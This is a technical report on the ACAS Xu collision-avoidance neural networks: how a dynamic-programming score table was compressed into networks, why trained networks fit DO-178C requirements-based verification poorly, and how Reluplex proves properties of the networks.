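# The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks: when a neural network can be verified against its requirements

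## What are ACAS Xu and requirements-based verification?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it estimates where a nearby aircraft is and how it is moving, and decides whether its own aircraft should turn. It bases this decision on a very large table of scores that engineers compute before any flight. Researchers have trained small neural networks to reproduce that table in far less memory. These networks have become a common test case for methods of proving properties of neural networks.

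To verify such a network, engineers need a statement of what it should do, known in aviation as a requirement. Requirements-based verification means showing, by test, analysis or proof, that software meets each written requirement. The ownship is the aircraft that carries the collision-avoidance system, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid.

### From written rules to a table of scores

Large airliners carry an older system, TCAS II (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). The US Congress mandated TCAS after midair collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) outlines its rule-based logic. The software extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small, it raises an alert. It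 then models a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation and the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough separation. The full logic also includes many special cases. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* reports that the charts defining the logic and its surveillance filters fill 744 pages.

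The rules assume that pilots behave as modelled, but sometimes they don't. Over Überlingen in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The second crew obeyed, but the first crew's pilot followed an air traffic controller and also descended, and the two aircraft collided. The TCAS logic of the time did not reverse the second crew's instruction. TCAS also raises many alerts in normal flying.

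ACAS X, the successor family, replaces most of those decision rules with a table of precomputed scores. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, lists the main members: Xa for commercial aircraft, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones and Xr for helicopters. TCAS II and ACAS Xa advise only climbs and descents, while ACAS Xu can also advise turns. According to Stroeve, its designers optimised the vertical and horizontal advice separately because the combined problem was too large to solve. The neural networks covered in this report reproduce the horizontal advice.

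The scores come from a Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. It has states (here, where the two aircraft are and how they are moving), actions (the possible advisories), probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and costs. The cost is high for a near mid-air collision and low for an alert or a reversal of an earlier advisory. The aim is to choose actions that keep the expected total cost low.

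Dynamic programming solves the problem backwards. The designers divide the possible states into a finite grid, start at the moment of potential collision, where the costs are known, and step back in time. At each step the cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the average cost of what may follow:

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min C(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in each. As an invented example, suppose a collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 1. One step before the critical moment, flying on leads to collision with probability 0.6, and climbing leads to it with probability 0.1. Flying on then costs 600, and climbing costs 1 + 100 = 101. Climbing is better, so the cost of that state is 101, and the calculation moves one step further back. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that this method accounts for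 every possible trajectory without listing them.

Nobody writes rules for the resulting behaviour, and some of it surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. In a simplified vertical version, the best action against an intruder at nearly the same altitude is sometimes to wait and see which aircraft ends up higher. The table also reflects flaws in its model. The same version gives no alert in the last five seconds before a collision because the model assumed that pilots need exactly five seconds to respond.

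### One encounter, read through the table

Seven state variables describe an encounter in the horizontal table. The grid sizes below come from *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) and are for the version studied there.

| Symbol | State variable | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder | 41 |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | 39 |
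| ψ | Heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | 39 |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | 12 |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 12 |
| τ | Time until loss of vertical separation | 10 |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | 5 |

For each combination of these values, called a grid state, the table holds five scores, one per advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

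In one example, the ownship is in level flight at 400 feet per second. The intruder is 4,000 feet away, five degrees to the left of the ownship's nose, at the same altitude and flying in the opposite direction at the same speed. If neither aircraft turns, they pass about 350 feet apart in about five seconds. That counts as a near mid-air collision, which Stroeve defines as a horizontal miss distance of at most 500 feet and a vertical one of at most 100 feet. By simple geometry, if the ownship turns immediately, a strong right turn widens the gap to about 600 feet, a weak right turn leaves it just short of 500, and a strong left turn cuts it to under 100.

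In flight, the system looks up scores in a table instead of working through this geometry. It first rounds each measured value to the nearest value on the grid. The grid's 39 directions cover a full circle, so they are a little over nine degrees apart on average, and rounding may change a five-degree bearing by several degrees. The vertical time τ is zero, since the aircraft already share an altitude, and the previous advisory is clear of conflict. Suppose the scores for that grid state are −41 for clear of conflict, −58 for weak left, −16 for weak right, −70 for strong left and −9 for strong right (again, invented figures). Strong right has the best score, so the system issues it. A second later, the aircraft have moved and the previous advisory is strong right, so the system uses another part of the table. The lookup includes the previous advisory to keep successive advice consistent.

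Real sensors are noisy, so the full system does not rely on a single reading. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that the system uses a set of possible states, each with a weight. For each advisory, it adds up the weighted scores across these states, then picks the advisory with the best total. The system needs every advisory's score in each state because it can't calculate these totals from the winning advisories alone.

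Papers on ACAS Xu differ on whether the highest or lowest score is best. Julian and colleagues treat the highest as best. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which applied a proof tool of the same name to networks trained from the table, treats the lowest as best, and Boniol and colleagues likewise describe the entries as expected costs to minimise. The conventions differ only in sign, because maximising rewards is equivalent to minimising costs. "Best-scoring" covers both, but anyone who copies a formal property from one paper into another's code should check the convention first.

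### What DO-178C requires of software

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011, as part of a series of documents that began in 1982. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of compliance with the regulations, though not the only one. The standard sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and software at the more critical levels must meet more objectives.

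Much of its method consists of refining high-level requirements into low-level ones. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski describes high-level requirements as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundary with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements contain enough detail for a programmer to write code from them. In TCAS, for example, a high-level requirement might be to alert when the projected miss distance is too small. A low-level one would specify how to calculate the vertical miss distance and which threshold to compare it with, and a line or two of code would then make the comparison and set a flag. A reviewer can start from either the code or the requirement and find the other. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarizes the principle as tracing every line of code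 to a requirement and every requirement to code.

Testing follows the same links. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes how engineers write tests from the requirements and check that every requirement has tests. They then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached suggests that a requirement or test is missing, or that the program contains something no requirement calls for.

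Requirements-based verification checks software against its requirements, so software can pass even when a requirement is bad. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit and found that it ultimately relies on the system requirements and a separate safety process.

### Why a trained network does not fit

A feed-forward ReLU network is a very simple program that passes a list of input numbers through a series of layers. Each node in a hidden layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by stored weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. In matrix form, a hidden layer computes V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where W_i holds the weights and B_i the biases. In ACAS Xu, the last layer outputs one score per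 advisory. Because each ReLU is made of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. For example, a network with two hidden nodes that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x) always returns x, but it uses one node when x is positive and the other when x is negative. The 45 prototype networks, trained on an early ACAS Xu table, each have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 nodes and five outputs, for a total of about 13,000 weights and biases per network.

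A training algorithm sets those numbers by adjusting them until the outputs come close to the desired ones. A reviewer cannot point to a requirement that explains why a certain weight is 0.31 and not 0.29, and changing it may slightly alter the advice in unrelated encounters. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore conclude that a trained model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C. The usual measure of code coverage fails too, because it is far too easy to satisfy. The code is a few loops of multiplication and addition, so a single arbitrary input can exercise all of it and reveal almost nothing about the behaviour stored in the weights.

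One way around the difficulty is to treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues do this for Level D software, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply anyway. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) applies the idea at the stricter Level C to a network that recognises airport signs. The approach is legitimate but limited, because code that computes the network correctly meets the low-level requirements whatever the network outputs. Assurance that the network behaves as intended then depends on the high-level requirements and on tests of the network against them. For a task like recognising signs in images, those tests can cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Regulators have since begun to write separate guidance for machine learning.

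### Three strengths of requirement

The score table can serve as a reference specification for the ACAS Xu networks because it gives the correct advisory for each of millions of grid states. This lets an engineer write much more detailed requirements on a network's outputs than usual, although the table doesn't explain the network's weights. These requirements come in three strengths, and results that look alike in a summary may concern requirements of different strengths. All three apply to a single evaluation of the network, which takes one state and returns one advisory.

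*Selected properties* have the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this condition". Katz and colleagues checked ten of them on the prototype networks. One is that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn, much as in the encounter above. Somebody has to choose the region for each property, and a proof covers every real-valued input in that region, including those between grid points, but none outside it.

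*Agreement at every grid state* means that the network and the table have the same best-scoring advisory at each point of the grid. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) make this the main functional requirement for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. They stress that it is stricter than any target for average accuracy, because a single wrong grid state violates it. The requirement is easy to check because the grid is finite. Each HCAS network has 53,792 grid states, and an evaluation took about 20 microseconds on the desktop processor they used, so checking every state takes about a second. But aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point, and a network that is right at two neighbouring points may still give an advisory between them that matches neither. Christensen and colleagues close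 this gap by rounding every measurement to the grid before it reaches the network, which makes the network as coarse as the table.

*Agreement over the continuous regions between grid states* removes the need for rounding. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work in which engineers divided the input space into boxes with edges at grid values, and a proof tool checked that every advisory the network could give inside each box was consistent with the table. This is the hardest of the three to prove. It is also the hardest to state, because a table has entries only at its grid points and someone must decide what it prescribes elsewhere. Julian and colleagues describe a table that uses the nearest grid point, whereas Christensen and colleagues describe the original implementations as interpolating between points. Under the nearest-point reading, an exact match would require the network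 to change its advice exactly halfway between neighbouring grid points with different advisories, which no trained network is likely to do. A workable requirement needs some slack, for instance by accepting inside a box any advisory that the table gives at one of its corners. But a network could then pass the test for every box and still differ from the table at a grid point.

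## How was the lookup table turned into neural networks?

Researchers turned to neural networks because the score table was too big for aircraft computers. The dynamic programming behind the horizontal advice produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Engineers made the table 180 times smaller by dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly. Julian, Lopez and colleagues started from this smaller table in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016). It has 120 million grid states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up 2.4 GB at four bytes per number.

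The logic had to run on older processors because certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated in 2018 that anything under 120 MB would fit, so the 2.4 GB table had to shrink by another factor of 20.

Ordinary file compression doesn't help, because the system needs the whole table in memory to handle several intruders at once. The 2016 paper describes folding the table along its left–right symmetry. The most accurate folded version changed the best-scoring advisory in only 0.34% of grid states but took up 812.6 MB. The smallest took up 172.7 MB, still over the target, and changed the best-scoring advisory in 11.61% of states. The 2018 paper reports results for decision trees, which sort states by a series of threshold tests and store average scores at the end of each path. Trees of up to 100 MB gave the wrong advisory in more than 6% of states.

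A network with about 600,000 weights and biases takes up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Its task is also easier than that of most networks, because the table already lists every grid state and the developers want the network to memorise all of them. A network that recognises road signs, by contrast, must classify images that weren't in its training data, so its developers test it on images they held back. Christensen and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu task as compressing a known function, and they train and test on the same data. An agreement rate measured this way has no sampling error, because it covers the whole grid.

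### Keeping the right advisory on top

The usual way to train a network to reproduce numbers is to minimise the average squared error. This gave accurate scores for ACAS Xu but often the wrong advisory, because in many states the best two scores are close together.

As an invented example, suppose the table gives strong right a score of −9.0 and weak right −9.6. One network outputs −9.5 and −9.2, and another outputs −8.5 and −10.0. Both are off by 0.5 on strong right and 0.4 on weak right, so they have the same total squared error, 0.41, even though the first ranks weak right above strong right and the second keeps the table's order.

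A network trained only to name the winning advisory would avoid this problem. But the system needs the scores themselves, both to weigh several possible states against each other when its sensors are noisy and to combine the advice for several intruders. Julian and colleagues therefore kept the squared error and made it asymmetric. If Q is the table's score for an advisory and q is the network's, the loss has the form

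loss = w · (q − Q)²

The weight w is normally 1. It rises to a larger number k when the network scores a losing advisory too high, and to 4k when it scores the winning advisory too low. The factor of 4 compensates for each state having four losing advisories and one winner. With k = 10 (again invented), the first network in the example has a loss of 40 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.16 = 11.6, while the second still has 0.41. Training now favours errors that leave the winning advisory with the best score.

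For each turn advisory, the network trained with plain squared error matched the table in 72–74% of the states where the table gives that advisory. Training with the asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%.

This protection applies only to the top-ranked advisory. In 2016, Julian and colleagues found that the network changed the best advisory in 2.07% of grid states, but changed the best two in 23.83%. Lower-ranked scores can affect the advice in flight, because an advisory that ranks second in each of several possible states may have the best total score across them.

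### From one network to 45

The single large network had seven inputs, one for each state variable, and six hidden layers. Training took four days on four graphics processors. In the version that Julian and colleagues reported in 2018, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of grid states.

It was also 50 times slower than the table. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer. The system may have to run hundreds of evaluations every second on a much slower processor, because it may be tracking 30 intruders, considering several possible states for each, and looking ahead to see how long an advisory will last.

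The team first tried pruning, which means deleting the connections with the smallest weights and retraining the rest. Other researchers had removed 90% of the connections in image-recognition networks without harm. Here, the error rate had doubled by the time 60% were gone, and the remaining savings were too small to matter.

Splitting the job among several networks worked better than using a single one. The table has nine values of τ, the time until loss of vertical separation, and five previous advisories, and the team trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. The system runs only the network that matches the current combination. Each network had six hidden layers of 45 nodes and about 11,000 parameters, so the whole set took up roughly as much memory as the single network. Finding an advisory took 3% less time than with the table. The drawback is that a network trained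 for one value of τ learns nothing from the states at another.

In simulation, the first set of small networks led to more near mid-air collisions than the table did. Julian and colleagues traced this increase to two features of the training data.

One was a sudden jump in the scores. Once the system has told an aircraft to turn, the table subtracts a penalty from the score for clear of conflict if the two aircraft, flying straight on, would pass within 4,000 feet of each other. This stops the system from ending an alert too early. The penalty applies in full as soon as the predicted separation drops below 4,000 feet. Far from the intruder, the score is about zero where the penalty doesn't apply and −15 or lower where it does. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate such a jump with a steep slope, and fitting that slope made its scores less accurate elsewhere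 too.

The penalty is easy to calculate without a table. Put the ownship at the origin, facing along the x-axis. The intruder is then at (ρ cos θ, ρ sin θ) and moves relative to the ownship with velocity (dx, dy) = (v_int cos ψ − v_own, v_int sin ψ). The time to closest approach is

t = −(ρ cos θ · dx + ρ sin θ · dy) / (dx² + dy²)

and the separation at that time is the length of the vector (ρ cos θ + t · dx, ρ sin θ + t · dy). For the example encounter in the previous section, dx is −800 and dy is 0. The closest approach again comes out at about 350 feet, so the penalty applies if the previous advisory was a turn. The team removed the penalty from the training data, trained the networks on the smoother scores, and added the penalty back to their output.

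The other problem came from the asymmetric loss. The system adjusts the scores in flight with what its designers call online costs. For example, after a strong turn it lowers the scores for clear of conflict and for weak turns, so that the strong turn doesn't end too soon. Suppose the table gives clear of conflict −5 and strong right −7. An online cost of 3 lowers clear of conflict to −8, so strong right now has the higher score. But the asymmetric loss tends to widen the gap between the highest score and the rest, so a network might output −4 and −9. The same online cost then lowers clear of conflict only to −7, which is still above strong right. The designers could no longer tune the system as they could with the table. The remedy was to apply the online costs before deciding which advisory the loss should treat as the highest-scoring one.

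### What the simulations found

Julian and colleagues reported two rounds of simulated encounters, with varied geometry and sensor noise. The first compared the single large network with the table in 1.5 million encounters. Before the second round, the developers revised the table's scores because the table issued too many split advisories, in which the system declares the aircraft clear of conflict partway through an encounter and then alerts again. The second round used the revised table and 10 million encounters, so its figures can't be compared with the first round's.

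| System | Near mid-air collision | Alert | Reversal | Split advisory | Relative runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 million encounters** | | | | | |
| Original table | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.555 | 0.0074 | – | 1 |
| Single large network | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.531 | 0.0069 | – | 50 |
| **10 million encounters** | | | | | |
| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.671 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 | 1 |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.567 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 | 0.97 |
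| Same, trained without the penalty | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.610 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 | 0.97 |
| Same, also trained with online costs | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.651 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 | 0.97 |

The first version of the 45 networks raised the probability of a near mid-air collision by 25% compared with the table. Removing the penalty from the training data cut the increase to 6%, and training with online costs brought the probability to 1.4% below the table's. The final networks also alerted slightly less often, but they reversed the direction of a turn about 16% more often.

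That last 1.4% is too small to count as an improvement. If every encounter counted equally, the table would have had 1,472 near mid-air collisions and the networks 1,451, and chance alone can easily move counts of that size by about 40. This check is rough, because both systems flew the same encounters and the simulations may weight common encounters more heavily, as the 2016 simulations did. Still, the small networks seem to have matched the table rather than improved on it. The single large network's advantage in the first round, about 18%, is more convincing.

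### How a copy can outperform its original

A network trained to imitate the table could do better than the table, because the table is itself an approximation. It holds scores only at grid points, and between them the system uses the score at the nearest point, so its advice changes in abrupt steps. The network is trained on the same scores but computes a continuous function, which may be closer to the scores that a much finer table would contain.

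In one simulated encounter from 2016, the table and the network both advised a left turn, but the network did so sooner. The aircraft that followed the network passed in front of the intruder. The one that followed the table could not get clear and switched direction to pass behind, too late to avoid a near mid-air collision. In a 2018 example, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and again avoided a near mid-air collision.

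The explanation is plausible, but neither paper tests it directly, for instance by comparing the network with a table that interpolates smoothly between grid points. A less accurate copy can also have fewer collisions for other reasons. One of the folded tables from 2016, which changed the best advisory in about 6% of states, cut the collision probability to 1.296 × 10⁻⁴, nearly as low as the network's, by alerting in 65% of encounters against the original table's 55%. The network's result is more impressive because it also reduced alerts. However, Julian and colleagues point out that their encounters were mostly near misses and that alerting earlier often produces more unnecessary alerts, so the network might not reduce alerts in ordinary traffic.

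An average over millions of encounters can also hide individual failures. The usual way of scoring collision-avoidance systems is to compare the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, criticize this measure because a system can do well on it and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened. They found such a case for the prototype networks.

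### A less flattering comparison

Boniol and colleagues, who mainly wanted to store the table exactly, also checked how well the public prototype networks reproduce it. They took five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, and compared each network's advisory with the table's at every grid state, grouping the states by whether the table's advisory was clear of conflict or a turn.

| Network | Agreement where the table says clear of conflict | Agreement where the table calls for a turn |
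|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

These networks give different advice from the table in 30–43% of the states that require a turn. An overall agreement rate would hide this because most states don't require one. If one state in ten required a turn, the first network would still agree with the table in about 94% of all states.

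The states that need a turn are concentrated at short range. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, report that about 95% of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 feet are clear of conflict, compared with 15% within 5,000 feet. They also found that at very short range the scores of competing advisories are close together, so a small error in a score can change which advisory is selected. The network may then differ from the table only slightly, advising a weak right turn instead of a strong one, or it may advise a turn in the wrong direction. The agreement rates of Boniol and colleagues count both errors equally.

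### Which table, and which networks?

Papers use the name ACAS Xu for several different tables and sets of networks, which matters when comparing a turn agreement of 57–70% with the seemingly inconsistent 90–94% reported in 2018.

| Table or networks | Description | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype table | 120 million grid states, over 2 GB | Julian and colleagues, 2016 |
| Updated prototype table | Scores revised to reduce split advisories | Julian and colleagues, 2018 |
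| Later tables | Five tables of about 90 million grid states, 944 MB each | Boniol and colleagues |
| Single large network | Seven inputs, about 600,000 parameters | Julian and colleagues, 2016 |
| 45 networks of the 2018 paper | Six hidden layers of 45 nodes each | Julian and colleagues, 2018 |
| 45 prototype networks | Six hidden layers of 50 nodes each; public | Bak and Tran |
| Retrained networks | Several shapes, trained on later tables | Damour and colleagues |
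| HCAS | 40 small networks with 53,792 grid states each; both speeds fixed at 200 ft/s | Christensen and colleagues |

HCAS is a simplified system related to ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues warn against using its memory figures as estimates for ACAS Xu, in which aircraft may fly at any speed up to 600 knots.

The table shows that the two agreement rates belong to different networks. The 90–94% rate is for the single large network, which had about 45 times as many parameters as each prototype network. For the small networks, the 2018 paper gives simulation results and example plots of their advice, but no agreement rate for turns. Those small networks have 45 nodes per layer, while the public ones have 50, so even the simulation results may not apply exactly to the networks that Boniol and colleagues checked.

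The tables also differ. The prototype table had 120 million states and nine values of τ. The grid that Boniol and colleagues describe has 449 million states, about 90 million for each previous advisory, and 10 values of τ. The extra value of τ accounts for little of the difference. Each of the 45 prototype networks had about 2.7 million states to learn, whereas the newer table has about 9 million for each combination of τ and previous advisory. For their tables, Boniol and colleagues cite ED-275, the European performance standard for ACAS Xu, which dates from December 2020, whereas researchers were already analysing the prototype networks in 2017.

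The 2026 check almost certainly compared the networks with a table they were not trained on, and some of the disagreement probably reflects changes in the table. This is an inference, since Boniol and colleagues don't discuss the difference between versions, but work by Damour and colleagues supports it. They compared networks with the later tables in a slice of the state space with fixed speeds and τ = 0, and stored the table's answers wherever they could not confirm that a network agreed. The earlier networks needed 974 kB of stored answers. Christensen and colleagues report that networks of the same shape as the prototypes, retrained on the later tables, needed 162 kB and agreed with the table in 95.4% of cases overall. The comparison is imperfect because the training method also changed, but it suggests that network size was not the main obstacle to matching the table.

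The 2018 changes to training could in principle also explain some of the gap. If the public networks learned scores without the clear-of-conflict penalty, and Boniol and colleagues did not add it back, the networks would output clear of conflict too often. But the penalty applies only when the previous advisory was a turn. Network 1 handles the states where the previous advisory was clear of conflict, so a missing penalty would not explain why it has the lowest turn agreement of the five.

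The results therefore do not contradict each other, and both show more errors in states where the table calls for a turn. Even the large network, tested on the table it was trained on, was wrong in 6–10% of the states that called for a given turn, compared with 2% of states overall. Measuring how much of the larger gap comes from the change of table would require running the five public networks on the prototype table. Without that test, the 57–70% figure shows how poorly these particular networks match the later tables, but it is weak evidence of how well small networks could match a table they had been trained on.

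## How can a property of such a network be proved?

Testing individual inputs cannot prove a property that covers infinitely many of them. Researchers therefore search the region for a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the condition. If a complete search shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the region. If the search finds one, anyone can check it by running the network on that input.

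In the earlier example, the network must advise a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. A counterexample would be an input in that region for which another advisory scores at least as well. There are four other advisories, so checking the property takes four searches. Each search adds one condition to the description of the region, such as "the score for weak right is no higher than the score for strong right" (the lowest score is best).

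### From a network to a set of equations

Every constraint in such a search is linear except the ReLU at each hidden node. The region sets upper and lower bounds on the inputs, the weights and biases give linear equations, and the extra condition is a linear inequality. Katz and colleagues represent each hidden node by two variables, b for its value before the ReLU and f for its value after. One equation links b to the previous layer, f appears in the equations of the next layer, and the ReLU becomes the condition f = max(0, b).

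Without that condition, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, would usually find an answer quickly. Each ReLU is either active (b ≥ 0 and f = b) or inactive (b ≤ 0 and f = 0), and it is linear in each case. A solver could try every combination of cases, but n nodes have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 hidden nodes of a prototype network.

No known algorithm avoids this kind of growth on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues show this by turning a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the negation of x is 1 − x, and one ReLU computes a clause:

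clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds the results of its n clauses, and the sum equals n only if every clause is true. So a method that could always decide quickly whether a network can output n could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also exclude values such as 0.5. The extra nodes printed in the paper don't do this, because they output zero at 0.5 and the paper's condition accepts zero. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, that expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is zero only at those two values.

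NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a network trained to copy a collision-avoidance table may be easier to analyse than one built to encode a logic puzzle.

### Reluplex, step by step

Earlier tools could handle networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex") could handle 300, mainly because it puts off choosing whether each ReLU node is active or inactive for as long as possible.

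The simplex method keeps a current value for every variable. It can set some of the variables freely, and the equations determine the rest. When a free variable is outside its bounds, the method changes it to an allowed value. When a determined variable is outside its bounds, the method first pivots, rewriting an equation so that this variable swaps roles with a free one. Reluplex adds a step for when f differs from max(0, b). It changes either f or b to make the two sides equal, even if that breaks another condition that it will have to fix later.

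Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the two-node network described earlier, which computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x) and so always returns its input. They ask whether an input x between 0 and 1 can produce an output y between 0.5 and 1. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ − f₂. (The paper prints a plus sign in the last equation, which would make the output |x|, but this doesn't affect the example because f₂ stays at zero.) All values start at zero.

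| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ − f₂ |
| Pivot and change f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| Repair the ReLU by changing b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Pivot and change x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
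| Pivot and change b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The last row meets every condition, so x = 0.5 is an answer. Reluplex found it without splitting the problem into an active and an inactive case.

Other questions need a split. One invented example is whether some x between −1 and 1 gives an output of at least x + 0.25. None does, because the output always equals x, but repairs alone can't show this because each one breaks something else. Once Reluplex has tried to fix the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem and treats the two cases separately. Here, splitting on the first node is enough, because each case also settles the second node. If the first node is active, x is at least 0. Then b₂ is at most 0, so f₂ is 0 and y equals x, which contradicts the requirement. If the first node is inactive, x is at most 0, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is −x, so y again equals x and contradicts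 the requirement.

The step from "x is at least 0" to "f₂ is 0" is an example of bound tightening. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs, because the tightened bounds settled the rest. Reluplex also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, Reluplex can abandon the last three at once.

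Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit for each question. Four logic solvers each answered at most two, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### The ten properties

The team then checked ten properties of the prototype networks. The times below are totals over all the networks on which the search finished.

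| | Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same region: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the advisory is not clear of conflict | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
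| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: the advisory is not clear of conflict | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
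| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left: clear of conflict | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

The short descriptions make the properties sound broader than they are. Here are the exact input ranges for two of them:

| Input | Property 3 | Property 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 250 to 400 ft |
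| Direction of intruder | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of the nose | 0.2 to 0.4 radians (11° to 23°) to the left |
| Heading of intruder | Within about 2.4° of directly opposite, on one side | Within about 0.3° of directly opposite, on one side |
| Ownship speed | At least 980 ft/s | 100 to 400 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | At least 960 ft/s | Up to 400 ft/s |

Property 5 covers about six billionths of its network's input space by volume. Volume is a crude measure, since close encounters matter far more than distant ones. But none of the ten properties covers the example encounter from the first section, with the intruder 4,000 feet away and slightly to the left. Property 7 covers every direction, every heading and every distance up to 60,760 feet in its own network's input space, but Reluplex timed out on it.

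Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, all for states in which the previous advisory was a turn. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory and so may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. This is plausible, since the property sets no limits on the intruder's direction, so its region includes aircraft straight ahead, and the table penalises a clear-of-conflict advisory after a turn if the projected paths pass too close. But people dropped the requirement after seeing the networks fail it, and to justify that they need a reason independent of the networks, such as evidence that the table ranks the advisories in the same way. A later section covers how the table itself performs on these properties.

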